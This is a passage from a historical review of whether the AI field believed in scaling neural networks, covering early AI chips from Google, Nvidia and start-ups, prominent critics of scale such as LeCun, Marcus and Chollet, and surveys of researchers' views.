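Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel CPU and an Nvidia GPU from the same period. The TPU was on average 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU across six networks, weighted by how much Google used each. Its speed ranged from the same as the GPU's on one LSTM to 60 times the GPU's on a simple layered network. The paper's best-known figure for energy, 30 to 80 times as much work per watt, leaves out the power used by the server that holds the chips. With the server included, the TPU did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as the CPU and 14 to 16 times as much as the GPU. By the time the paper came out, Nvidia was selling GPUs two generations newer than the one tested.

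Most of the networks used only a fraction of the TPU's top speed. To reach that speed, the chip has to use each byte of weights about 1,350 times before fetching another. One common network processed requests in batches of 200, which limited it to 200/1,350, or 15%, of the top speed, and it reached 13%. Larger batches would have exceeded its seven-millisecond time limit.

Six networks made up 95% of the first TPU's work, and each had between 5 million and 100 million weights. AlexNet had 60 million, and researchers at Google Brain had already trained networks with billions. In a simulation, the six networks ran slightly slower with a larger multiplication grid. The first TPU is therefore good evidence that Google expected to run fairly small networks extremely often, but almost no evidence about whether it expected networks to become enormous.

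DatacenterDynamics noted that people never used voice search quite as much as the forecast behind Google's chip had assumed. But an engineer on the project told Gartenberg (2024), in *TPU transformation*, that the team had expected to build fewer than 10,000 chips and ended up building more than 100,000, for advertising, search, AlphaGo and other uses.

### A second version that could train

The second TPU, which Google announced in 2017, could train networks as well as run them, and is better evidence of a belief in scale than the first. Norm Jouppi, who led the design of the first chip, told Gartenberg that in late 2014 the team "realized training capability was the limiting factor to producing models". Google used fast connections to link 256 of the new chips into one machine, so that many could work on the same network.

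This fits the claim that models improve with scale, which Jeff Dean illustrated with his chart of accuracy against scale. If more training makes better models, and better models make better products, a machine built for training pays for itself. But Jouppi was recalling the decision ten years later, after it had become a famous success.

The designers also avoided tailoring the chip to any particular kind of model. Jouppi said they did not know what models would look like in two to eight years, only that the models would be "based on tensor math", meaning operations on matrices and larger arrays of numbers. The designers gave up the last 10 to 20% of performance to keep the chip flexible. The transformer, which came out the month after Google announced the chip, consists mostly of matrix multiplications.

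### How much Nvidia had at stake

Nvidia already sold the GPUs that researchers used, so it could start with software. In 2014 it released cuDNN, a library of ready-made GPU routines for the most common operations in deep networks. Nvidia's *Accelerate Machine Learning with the cuDNN Deep Neural Network Library* reported that a GPU with the library trained a standard image network more than ten times as fast as a CPU, though most of that speedup came from the GPU. Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014) found in *cuDNN* that adding the library to a popular program that already used GPUs made it 36% faster and saved memory, which left room for larger models.

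In the announcement, Nvidia also commented on general AI, which was rare for a chip maker. It described a computer that could do any work a human can do as the field's original goal, and said that reaching it "still appears to be in the distant future" (Nvidia, 2014). Nvidia was interested in the useful tools that had come out of the attempt. It let developers download the library for free and made money from the GPUs that run it.

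Two years later, deep learning was still one of several interests for Nvidia. In February 2016, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, named four growth opportunities: PC gaming, virtual reality, deep learning and self-driving cars. He said the company was "especially excited about deep learning" (Nvidia (2016)). But its research spending had fallen slightly in fiscal year 2016, from $1.36 billion to $1.33 billion, and it had returned $800 million to shareholders. In the fourth quarter, data centre revenue rose 10% from a year earlier to $97 million, while revenue from gaming GPUs rose 21%, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on the Fourth Quarter and Fiscal Year 2016 Results*.

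That April, Nvidia launched the DGX-1, an eight-GPU computer built for deep learning, and advertised it as a way to train larger networks in less time. Huang delivered the first one to OpenAI in August. He had written "To the future of computing and humanity" on the case (Fortune, 2016). Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, said on that occasion that deep learning models "always work better" as researchers scale them up (Engadget, *DGX-1*). He also called more compute an easy way to get better models (Tom's Hardware).

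Nvidia's largest commitment was Volta, a chip design it announced in May 2017. Its first chip, the V100, had 640 "tensor cores", each of which multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices in one step. That takes 64 multiplications and as many additions, so at about 1.46 billion cycles a second the chip reaches

640 cores × 128 operations × 1.46 billion ≈ 120 trillion operations a second

The rest of the chip reached 15 trillion at ordinary precision, according to Michael Feldman (2017) of the supercomputing site TOP500. Huang said that deep learning "has insatiable demand for processing power" and that AI would "automate intelligence" (Nvidia (2017)). The second phrase comes close to a claim about general AI, but it appeared in a press release for a new product, and Huang did not say that larger networks would be enough.

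He put the cost of developing Volta at about $3 billion (BigDATAwire's *Nvidia’s Mammoth Volta GPU Aims High for AI, HPC* (2017)). That would have been about three-quarters of Nvidia's total research spending over three years, so the figure probably includes work shared with other products. The V100 also had circuits for high-precision arithmetic, which is needed for scientific simulations but not for neural networks. If deep learning had disappointed, Nvidia could still have sold the chip to supercomputer centres.

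| Period | Total revenue | Data centre revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2016 | $5.01 billion | $0.34 billion | 7% |
| Year to January 2017 | $6.91 billion | $0.83 billion | 12% |
| February to April 2017 | $1.94 billion | $0.41 billion | 21% |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | $68.1 billion | $62.3 billion | 91% |

The two annual figures come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2017 Results*, the third from Feldman's *NVIDIA Reports Strong First Quarter on Record Datacenter Revenue* (2017), and the last from Nvidia's results for early 2026. Data centre revenue also includes scientific computing and remote desktops, so deep learning accounted for only part of the figures in the table. Gaming brought in 59% of revenue in the year to January 2017 and contributed two and a half times as much to that year's growth as data centres did. Nvidia was investing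 seriously in a fast-growing market without risking the whole company on it.

### Three start-ups and what they assumed about future models

Start-ups had no gaming business to fall back on. They had to guess what networks would look like several years ahead and design their hardware around those guesses.

**Nervana**, founded in San Diego in 2014, raised about $25 million. Intel bought it in August 2016 for a reported $350 million or more, and promised that November to make training a hundred times faster by 2020. Nervana correctly expected training to consist mostly of large matrix multiplications. It also expected enough precision from its own number format, Flexpoint, in which all the numbers in an array share one scale. If the largest is just under 4 and each number has 16 bits, the steps between possible values are about 0.00012, and a value of 0.00001 becomes zero. Intel dropped Flexpoint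 for a format in which each number has its own scale. The first Nervana chip Intel offered for training came out in late 2019. Within weeks, Intel bought a competitor, Habana Labs, for about $2 billion, and soon stopped work on the Nervana chip. Sales of Habana's chips then fell short of Intel's modest target of $500 million for 2024.

**Graphcore**, of Bristol, England, had raised more than $300 million by the end of 2018, when investors valued it at $1.7 billion. It expected future models to be irregular networks of small operations instead of a few huge multiplications. Its first chip therefore had 1,216 cores that could each run a different program, with 300 megabytes of memory on the chip and no large external memory. At two bytes per weight, AlexNet would fit in 120 megabytes, but GPT-2 needs 3 gigabytes, ten times the chip's memory. Language models grew larger and continued to rely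 on big matrix multiplications, which suited GPUs. Graphcore had revenue of only $2.7 million in 2022, and SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for about $600 million, less than investors had put in.

Graphcore's investors in 2017 included Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Demis Hassabis. All three expected AI to need a great deal of compute, but Graphcore's chips did not become the main source of it.

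**Cerebras**, the Californian company that OpenAI considered merging with, had raised about $200 million by the end of 2018. It assumed that moving data between chips would limit the training of large networks. Chip factories normally cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into dozens of chips. Cerebras made one chip from almost a whole wafer, with 57 times the area of the V100. The chip came out in 2019 with 18 gigabytes of memory, enough for the weights of a network with 9 billion parameters and more than GPT-2 needed. But GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters a year later, and in 2021 Cerebras added a way to store the weights outside the chip and stream them in.

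Cerebras has done best of the three, though for years it depended heavily on one customer, the Emirati company G42. It set out to speed up training, but its largest success came from running trained models, the purpose for which Google had built the first TPU. In January 2026, OpenAI became its biggest customer by agreeing to buy more than $10 billion worth of computing, mainly to answer users faster. Cerebras's chips suit this work because a model's weights must be read for every word it generates, and memory on the chip itself is very fast.

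### What later accounts leave out

Accounts written after Nvidia and OpenAI succeeded tend to read more into Nvidia's early decisions. Confino (2024) wrote in Fortune that one might say Huang "helped sire" the current AI movement by giving OpenAI the DGX-1. The machine was useful, but it had only eight GPUs, and by July 2017 OpenAI had a cluster of 600.

Intel and Graphcore's investors also expected demand for deep learning to grow quickly, and they were right. They lost money because the chips came late, lacked good software or suited the wrong kind of model. Their losses are therefore not evidence against scale, nor do Nvidia's profits provide evidence that Huang understood the future of AI better than they did.

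All these companies expected customers to want much more computation for neural networks. The prospect of each user speaking to its services for three minutes a day was reason enough for Google to build its first chip. Nvidia needed only researchers who believed that more compute would improve their results, and it didn't have to agree with them about how far the improvement would go. OpenAI pointed out in its 2018 analysis that chips built for such ordinary uses could serve much larger training runs, whether or not their makers had expected those runs.

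## Leading researchers who thought scale was not enough

The leading critics of scale also expected larger networks to do better, and several of them had invented the methods that others wanted to scale up. Between 2015 and 2018, they argued that these methods lacked something more data and computing power would not supply, but they disagreed about what was missing.

### What each critic rejected

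Most of them rejected the claim that scale with few new ideas leads to AGI. In *A Path to AI* (2017), Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, rejected it for the two kinds of training behind most results up to then. He wrote that supervised learning was insufficient for "real" AI, and that reinforcement learning without a model of the world worked in games but not in reality. Yoshua Bengio said in *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford's 2018 book of interviews, that the concepts of deep learning were here to stay but were "not enough to get us to AGI". At DeepMind, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) argued in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* that very few of the possible designs for general AI would work. They wanted researchers to take guidance from the brain because it was the only proof that such intelligence is possible.

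François Chollet, the Google engineer who wrote the Keras software library, accepted in *The limitations of deep learning* (2017) that large enough models with enough examples were sufficient for perception. But he thought that programming, science and long-term planning were out of reach "no matter how much data you throw at them".

The psychologist Gary Marcus thought scale was not enough even for fast perception. His *Deep Learning* (2018) disputed Andrew Ng's statement that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second. He pointed out that image networks had mistaken 3D-printed turtles for rifles, which no healthy person would do. Marcus conceded that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique, but he objected that real data is always finite.

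In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues made the narrower argument that scaling up pattern recognition would not produce machines that learn as people do. They said their article had little bearing on AI that doesn't try to imitate people. Geoffrey Hinton's doubts were mostly about how networks recognise objects and whether they learn in the right way.

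None of these critics seriously challenged the claim that gains from scale are predictable. Marcus quoted Chollet's December 2017 remark that vision and speech had entered "diminishing returns territory", but that is consistent with Baidu's power laws, which also have diminishing returns.

### Learning from too many examples

Lake and colleagues compared people with DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) on the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo. A professional player had practised for about two hours. DQN trained on 924 hours of play and scored less than a tenth as much. Two later versions reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score, but the version that reached 83% was below 3.5% after two hours, when random play scores about 1.5%, and at 46% after 231 hours. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched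 the professional after at most 20 minutes of practice.

A reviewer objected that people bring years of experience to the game, while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, since a machine also needs prior knowledge it can apply to new tasks.

LeCun argued that such knowledge must come from the senses, because only they supply enough information. A reward carries a few bits and a label between 10 and 10,000, but predicting the next frames of a video gives millions of bits, though unreliable ones. He cited Hinton's calculation that the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds, so the brain needs roughly 10⁵ pieces of information a second to set them all. Someone who received a ten-bit label every second would collect only 10¹⁰ bits in a lifetime, or one bit for every 10,000 connections. For this reason, according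 to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), LeCun compared intelligence to a cake at the NIPS conference in 2016, with unsupervised learning as the bulk of the cake, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry.

This is an argument for large amounts of a different kind of data, so it is compatible with much of the case for scale. LeCun included missing words in text among the things a machine should learn to fill in. After GPT-3, *The Scaling Hypothesis* used his cake metaphor, saying that "the cake layers are finally rising".

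LeCun's example of common sense was a Winograd schema, a sentence with a pronoun that only knowledge of the world can resolve. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. On a standard set of such sentences, GPT-2 got 70.7% right in 2019 and GPT-3 got 88.3% right in 2020, with no examples to learn from. The two models have nearly the same design, so most of the gain came from scale, although some of the sentences were in GPT-3's training text. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Marcus and his co-authors accepted that language models had passed the test but not that they had common sense.

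LeCun also wanted machines to learn from video, where results have been weaker. If a ball might roll left or right, a network that minimises its average error predicts a blur of both. He hoped to solve this with adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell predicted frames from real ones, so that the first must predict one plausible future. In June 2025, researchers at Meta (formerly Facebook) released IntPhys 2, which tests the ability to judge whether events in a video are physically possible. People were almost always right, while most of the models tested did little better than guessing.

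Whether machines now learn from few examples depends on whether their earlier training counts. Marcus invented the word "schmister," for a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, to show that people can use a new concept after hearing one definition. GPT-3, which differed from GPT-2 mainly in scale, could also use made-up words in sensible sentences after a single definition, but it had first trained on hundreds of billions of words. In 2025, Sutskever still thought that poor generalization from experience was the most fundamental problem.

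In Atari games, the improvement came from a new method. EfficientZero (2021) learned a model of each game and used it to plan, much as Lake and colleagues had recommended. After only two hours of training on each of 26 games, it beat the human score on the median game, though it still scored far below humans on Frostbite.

### Failing outside the training data

Marcus thought many of his ten complaints came from one weakness, which he had demonstrated in 1997. He trained small networks to return any binary number they were given, but showed them only even numbers. They did well on some new even numbers but failed on every odd one. For example, they returned 14 when given 15.

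This happened because even numbers end in 0 in binary. The network learned to output 0 for the last digit whatever the input, and no example required it to copy the last input. Marcus found that adding neurons or layers did not help. Training on more even numbers would not have helped either.

Chollet described the same weakness geometrically. A network smoothly bends one space into another, like uncrumpling a ball of paper, and is reliable only where it has many examples close together, which he called "local generalization". To land a rocket on the moon, a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches, whereas people can work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts.

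Marcus supported this view with a recent experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added one misleading sentence to each passage in the question-answering test SQuAD. The average accuracy of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%.

Supporters of scale can reply that a network doesn't have to extrapolate if its training data is broad enough. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the example of video game agents that do worse on new levels after training on hundreds, but begin to generalize after training on thousands. The essay explains that memorising is easy at first but takes more room as examples accumulate. There are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers, and a general method of addition eventually takes less room than a list.

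In 2020, GPT-3 , given a few examples in its prompt, got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80% of three-digit ones, 26% of four-digit ones and 9% of five-digit ones. OpenAI found very few of the problems in the training text, so the model had learned more than a list of answers, but it had not learned a rule that works for numbers of any length.

Chollet wrote that a network could not learn to produce a codebase from a product description, even if it were trained on millions of descriptions paired with the code engineers wrote for them. By 2026, coding agents did this routinely and often finished tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Chollet was wrong about how far neural networks could go in programming. But these agents also depend on transformers, reinforcement learning, and running and correcting their code, so they don't show that the networks of 2017 needed only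 more data.

In 2019, Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test meant to make training data less useful. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. According to Chollet, scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, while language models grew enormously. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had been trained partly on the public puzzles, scored 76%, or 88% with far more compute per puzzle. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and argued that nobody could have achieved it by adding compute to GPT-4. On a harder version released in March 2025, the best models scored a few per cent at first and more than 50% by December.

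Larger pre-training runs had barely raised the ARC score. It rose when reinforcement learning taught models to reason at length before answering. That method also uses a lot of compute, so the result is evidence against scaling pre-training alone, not against scale in general.

Reasoning models still failed in some unfamiliar cases. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers tested them on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n discs. Leading models solved small versions but failed completely at around ten discs, which require 1,023 moves. Critics replied that few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake, and that the same models could write a short program to solve the puzzle for any number of discs.

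Current systems use programs, which brings them closer to what the critics had proposed. Marcus wanted hybrids of neural networks and symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit rules and variables. Chollet predicted a blend of learned networks and "formal algorithmic modules" in *The future of deep learning*, the sequel to his first essay. Marcus argued in 2025 that models which run code had proved him right. He is partly right, but the networks learned to write the programs, mostly by training on large amounts of code.

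### Causes and combinations

Several critics thought that networks learned correlations but could not learn causes. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causal reasoning, said in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) that deep learning was stuck at curve fitting. He said it was "a mathematical fact, not opinion" that associations were not enough.

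A barometer illustrates his point. Suppose a storm follows on 80% of days when the needle is low and on 10% of other days. A network trained on weather records will learn these figures. Pushing the needle down by hand does not change the chance of a storm, but the records alone, however many days they cover, fit equally well with a world in which low needles cause storms.

Pearl is right that mathematics limits what any system can learn from passive observation, but text from the internet also describes experiments and explains why things happen. Bengio told Ford that machines should act and observe the effects, and coding agents now do this whenever they change a program and rerun it.

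Tests of whether language models can reason about causes have given mixed results. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly identified which of two real-world quantities causes the other 97% of the time, though perhaps often by recalling what people had written. The same year, Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave 17 models only a list of correlations and asked what these implied about causes. The models did little better than chance.

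Bengio also wanted networks to think in terms of a few abstract concepts. In Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, the example is a pile of blocks about to topple. Nobody can predict where every block will land, and a network that tries to predict every pixel will fail. But it may be easy to predict whether the blocks will fall off the table. Bengio proposed a network with these parts:

1. An encoder turns everything the agent has observed into a very large list of numbers, h.
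2. An attention mechanism picks out a handful of elements from h to form a small "conscious state", c, which works like a single thought.
3. A verifier later compares c with the new h and scores how well the thought fits what happened.

Bengio argued that training on prediction alone would not work, because the attention mechanism would choose facts that are trivially easy to predict. He did not specify what else to reward, and suggested starting with toy experiments. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) developed the idea further, proposing that each piece of knowledge people can easily put into words links only a few variables. Reasoning models also work through short statements about a few things at a time, but they learned to do so from text and rewards, without a built-in conscious state.

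Another proposed test was whether networks could combine familiar parts in new ways. In 2017, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks to turn commands into actions. Networks that had learned "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" failed on "jump twice" and similar commands about 99% of the time. Google researchers returned to the test in 2022 with a large language model from OpenAI. When they used 14 examples to teach the model to break each command into simpler ones, it was right at least 99% of the time. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, the same model was right only 16% of the time on the hardest version of the test, so it needed the right prompt as well as scale.

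A year later, Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that a small transformer trained on a long series of invented miniature languages could combine new words about as systematically as people. It needed neither built-in symbols nor great size, so the result counts against both Marcus's position and the strongest claims for scale.

Hassabis and colleagues thought the hardest challenge might be to build an agent that plans at several levels, is truly creative and solves problems that "currently elude even the human mind". By late 2026, AI systems had solved some such problems by proving several long-standing mathematical conjectures. These systems combined large pre-trained networks with reinforcement learning, long computation and often automatic proof checking.

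### The wrong learning rule

In September 2017, Hinton told Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, the method used to train nearly all neural networks, which he had helped popularize. Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* quotes his advice to "throw it all away and start again". Marcus cited the interview a few months later as notable support.

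Hinton soon clarified to Ford that he had been talking about the brain, which may not use backpropagation. He said that if the brain uses another method, that method would be worth trying in machines, but that giving up backpropagation would be "crazy". His earlier remark is therefore poor evidence that he expected deep learning to fail.

Hinton's work on capsule networks is better evidence of what he thought was missing. A convolutional network can recognise a cup in any part of an image because it reuses its filters, but this doesn't help with changes in rotation, tilt or size. Hinton and two colleagues argued that the network must either store detectors for every combination of these changes or train on labelled examples of every combination. If each kind of change has ten settings, three kinds give 1,000 combinations and six give a million.

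A capsule is a group of neurons that represents whether a part is present and how it is positioned. The capsules for a handle and a rim each predict the position of the whole cup, and if their predictions agree, the network detects a cup. A handle's place on the cup is the same from every viewing angle, so the network has to learn the relation only once.

In MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), Hinton said of his capsule theory that "this thing just has to be right". Capsules had not improved his networks much by then, and they never became a standard method. Researchers instead removed built-in structure. The Vision Transformer of 2020 dropped most of the convolutional design and, after training on Google's 300 million labelled images, did as well as the best convolutional networks.

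ObjectNet, a 2019 collection of photographs of household objects at odd angles and in odd places, tested the weakness Hinton had described. Image networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. In 2022, CoCa, a Google model trained on billions of images, scored 82.7% on ObjectNet. More varied data had largely overcome the problem for everyday objects without a new learning rule, and developers still train the leading models of 2026 with backpropagation.

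Hassabis and colleagues had a related worry that has lasted better. A network that learns task A and then task B tends to overwrite what it knew about A. DeepMind's remedy, elastic weight consolidation, imitates the way the brain protects important connections. While the network learns B, training minimises

loss on B + λ × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is a weight's value after task A, Fᵢ measures how much the weight matters for A, and λ sets the overall strength of the protection. The second term resists changes to important weights and lets the rest move more freely. Developers of language models mostly avoid the problem by mixing all their data into long training runs and then keeping the weights fixed. A model can use what it reads during a conversation, but its weights do not change. Scale has made this less of a handicap, but it has not given models the ability to learn continually as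 people do.

### How the critics' views changed

*Meeting of the Minds* reports that Hinton, LeCun and Bengio were still speaking about deep learning's limits, and how to overcome them, at a New York conference in February 2020. Hinton's views later changed more than those of any other critic. When GPT-3 appeared three months after the conference, he joked that the answer to life, the universe and everything was "just 4.398 trillion parameters", which is 2⁴². He left Google in May 2023, partly because he had changed his mind about how human and digital intelligence compare, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He had come to suspect that backpropagation might be a better way to learn than the brain's.

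Bengio's forecast for human-level AI changed more than his view of what deep learning lacked. He had refused to give Ford a date for AGI, saying only that it would not come in the next few years. In a 2019 interview reported by JPT, he still said that deep learning had to get beyond pattern recognition to cause and effect. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that he and others had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but that it might be only years or decades away.

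LeCun's views have changed the least. In February 2019 he updated his cake analogy, renaming its largest part "self-supervised learning", now the common term for training on text without labels. But he continued to argue that language models lack a proper model of the world. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models. *Learning World Models* (2018), a page about one of his early talks on the subject, describes him as still advocating an alternative to language models.

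Hassabis now gives scale a much larger role. In December 2025 he said developers must push scaling as far as possible, because it would be at least a key component of AGI and could be all of it. He still suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed, and he has named continual learning among the abilities current systems lack.

Chollet accepted after o3 that AI could adapt to new problems, but he credited this to new ideas. Marcus published another essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and he still calls for hybrid systems. His forecast of a wall has held up badly, but his claim that deep learning would need other techniques is harder to judge because developers have added so many of them since 2018.

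## How common these convictions were in machine learning

Nearly all the believers and critics whose views are on record were prominent, so their statements don't show what most researchers thought. Two believers gave opposite accounts of the common view. In August 2015, Ilya Sutskever told Beyer that "everybody knows" to collect a lot of data and train a big network. Dario Amodei, recalling the end of 2014, told Fridman that "everyone was always saying" the field lacked the algorithms it needed.

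Both can be right, because they had different goals in mind. Sutskever was talking about a particular problem, and he added that the network might not solve it perfectly but would do better than any method without deep learning. That is close to the improvement claim. Amodei remembers people saying that nobody had worked out how to match the human brain. Sutskever would probably have agreed, since in the same interview he called learning more from less data a "huge open problem" and expected new ideas to come from a better understanding of unsupervised learning.

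The same year, Andrew Ng said it was unpopular in academia to credit computing power and data with much of the progress. His remark is harder to reconcile with Sutskever's, though a researcher could know that more data helps and still give algorithms most of the credit. A survey the following year asked researchers how they divided the credit.

### How researchers divided the credit in 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the survey for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) in May and June 2016. They invited 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 352 replied (21%). About four-fifths of the respondents worked in academia.

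The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, so that people with strong views about AI would not be more likely to answer. On average, respondents had about 40% fewer citations and 2.5 fewer years in the field than a sample of those who did not reply. Grace and colleagues considered these differences small.

Some survey respondents estimated how much less AI would have progressed over the previous ten years if one of its inputs had grown more slowly. *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account by AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey, reports the median estimates.

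| Input | What respondents had to imagine | Median loss of progress | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Its cost fell 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 64 |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress in them | 50% | 59 |
| Training data | Half as much effort to enlarge and share datasets | 40% | 71 |
| Funding | Half as much | 40% | 68 |
| Researchers | Half as much effort | 30% | 71 |

The median for hardware is high. On a logarithmic scale, a 5-fold fall in cost is 54% of a 20-fold fall (log 5 / log 20 = 0.54), so someone who thought progress was proportional to the logarithm of the fall in hardware costs would have answered 46%.

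But the median for algorithms was just as high, so the answers can't be shares of the credit. They make more sense if the effect of each input depends on the other. For example, if progress equals hardware multiplied by algorithms, halving either one halves progress.

The wording may also have affected the figures. The hardware question included 75% and 20% as example answers, the data question included only 20%, and the algorithm question included none. Each median comes from about 60 or 70 people.

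A mostly academic group typically gave hardware as much weight as algorithms, which suggests that Ng's opinion was less unpopular than he thought. Other researchers treated it as common knowledge that scale improves results. The abstract of Baidu's *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* called this "widely believed" in December 2017, and Google's BERT team wrote in 2018 that the benefit of size for translation and language modelling had long been known. Both teams worked for companies with large computing clusters, where the belief was probably more common than elsewhere.

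The survey questions covered 2006 to 2016, so the answers don't show whether respondents expected the next ten years to be similar. They also don't separate two benefits of cheaper hardware, which lets researchers train larger networks and test more ideas on small ones. A respondent who cared only about testing more ideas would still have given a high answer.

### What researchers wrote about and how they reacted to scale

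The keywords of papers submitted to ICLR, a conference devoted mainly to deep learning, give little sign that the field was preoccupied with size. ICLR had 1,013 submissions in 2018, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2018 Venue Overview*. The most common keywords were deep learning, reinforcement learning, unsupervised learning, neural networks, optimization and representation learning. None of these refers to larger models, more data or more compute. This is weak evidence, because keywords describe a paper's subject, and a researcher can use a larger network in a paper about something else.

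Researchers who believed in scale also had academic incentives to write about something else. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined 100 highly cited NIPS and ICML papers, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. Performance, generalization, efficiency and novelty were among the merits researchers most often claimed for their work. Making a known network ten times larger may improve its performance, but it is neither new nor efficient.

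Very large experiments were rare. OpenAI's 2018 analysis of training compute originally used 15 systems from a period of more than five years, far fewer than the number of papers submitted to a single conference. OpenAI chose those systems partly because they were well known, so the list is not a full count. Still, few researchers had trained models at that scale, and most could not have tested a strong claim about it.

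Researchers could believe in scale without a huge budget. Radford and colleagues submitted their work on the sentiment unit to ICLR 2018, and they wrote in the first lines of the abstract that the result depended on "sufficient amounts of capacity, training data, and compute time". They had trained the network on four GPUs for a month, which many university groups could have afforded.

OpenAI published GPT-1 and OpenAI Five on its own website, so neither has the public reviews that many conference papers have. Google's BERT team compared its model with GPT-1, which is the clearest sign that other researchers took GPT-1 seriously, but the team credited reading in both directions more than size. After OpenAI Five, Alex Irpan gave hardware only slightly more credit than before. These reactions are consistent with a field that accepted large networks as useful but had not concluded that size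 mattered most.

The response to Baidu's paper on power laws, *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically*, is the best test of interest in the claim that scaling is predictable. A computing blog reviewed the paper almost four months after it appeared. The reviewer had found it through Nathan Benaich's quarterly summary of AI news, so the result had reached people who followed the field for business as well as research.

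Epoch AI's *Scaling Laws Literature Review* dates the modern study of scaling laws to the Baidu paper, and says that such research became widely known and entered practice only recently. But physicists and statisticians had studied how error falls with the number of examples since at least the early 1990s. Before 2019, many researchers must have drawn a learning curve, but few had argued in print that such curves were regular enough to use for planning.

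### Language researchers in 2022

The surveys from before GPT-2 had no question about whether scale would be sufficient for anything. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked a version of this question about natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* They ran their survey in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and a few months before ChatGPT.

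Respondents said whether they agreed that larger versions of established techniques would be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem, given the computing power and data that could exist this century. This is a task sufficiency claim about all of language. They then guessed how many other respondents would agree.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up can solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
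| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Representations based on linguistic theory will be necessary for some important problems | 50% | 31–38% |

The guess in the last row is a range because Michael and colleagues report only that respondents underestimated agreement with this statement and two similar ones by 12 to 19 points. The gap in the first row is the largest for any question in the survey.

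Still, 57% agreed that recent work on large-scale models was a significant step towards AGI. Many language researchers therefore rejected the strong claim but held roughly the position that Yoshua Bengio and Demis Hassabis had taken before GPT-2, that scale helps but something else is also needed.

The 17% figure is uncertain. It comes from 327 researchers, about 5% of those with at least two recent papers at the field's main conferences. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four points, and this sample was not random. About 58% of respondents worked in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body. Of the respondents, 37% had found the survey through Twitter.

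Resentment may also have lowered the figure. Nearly three-quarters of respondents thought private companies had too much influence on the field, and those respondents were more likely to say that it focused too much on scale (a correlation of 0.43). Some may have been unwilling to endorse a view that implied a few companies would control their field's future. On the other hand, respondents in 2022 had already seen GPT-3 and could count the transformer as an established technique. In 2018, agreeing would have required much more faith, so agreement was probably lower.

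The claim was much more respectable for fast perception, such as recognising an object or a spoken word. Sutskever, Jeff Dean and Ng all made it in some form, and even the critic François Chollet accepted it. Machine learning researchers in the 2016 survey were optimistic about such tasks, giving even odds that AI would transcribe accented speech in a noisy room as well as a typical person within about eight years. But they did not say whether they expected larger networks or better methods to achieve this.

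### Human-level AI and the methods it would need

An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), did include questions about methods. Starting a few weeks after AlexNet's victory, they polled four groups between November 2012 and May 2013: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at two conferences on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. Of the 549 people polled, 170 replied, including 29 of the most cited authors.

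They chose from a list the approaches that might contribute most to a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They could choose as many as they liked:

| Approach | Chosen by |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |

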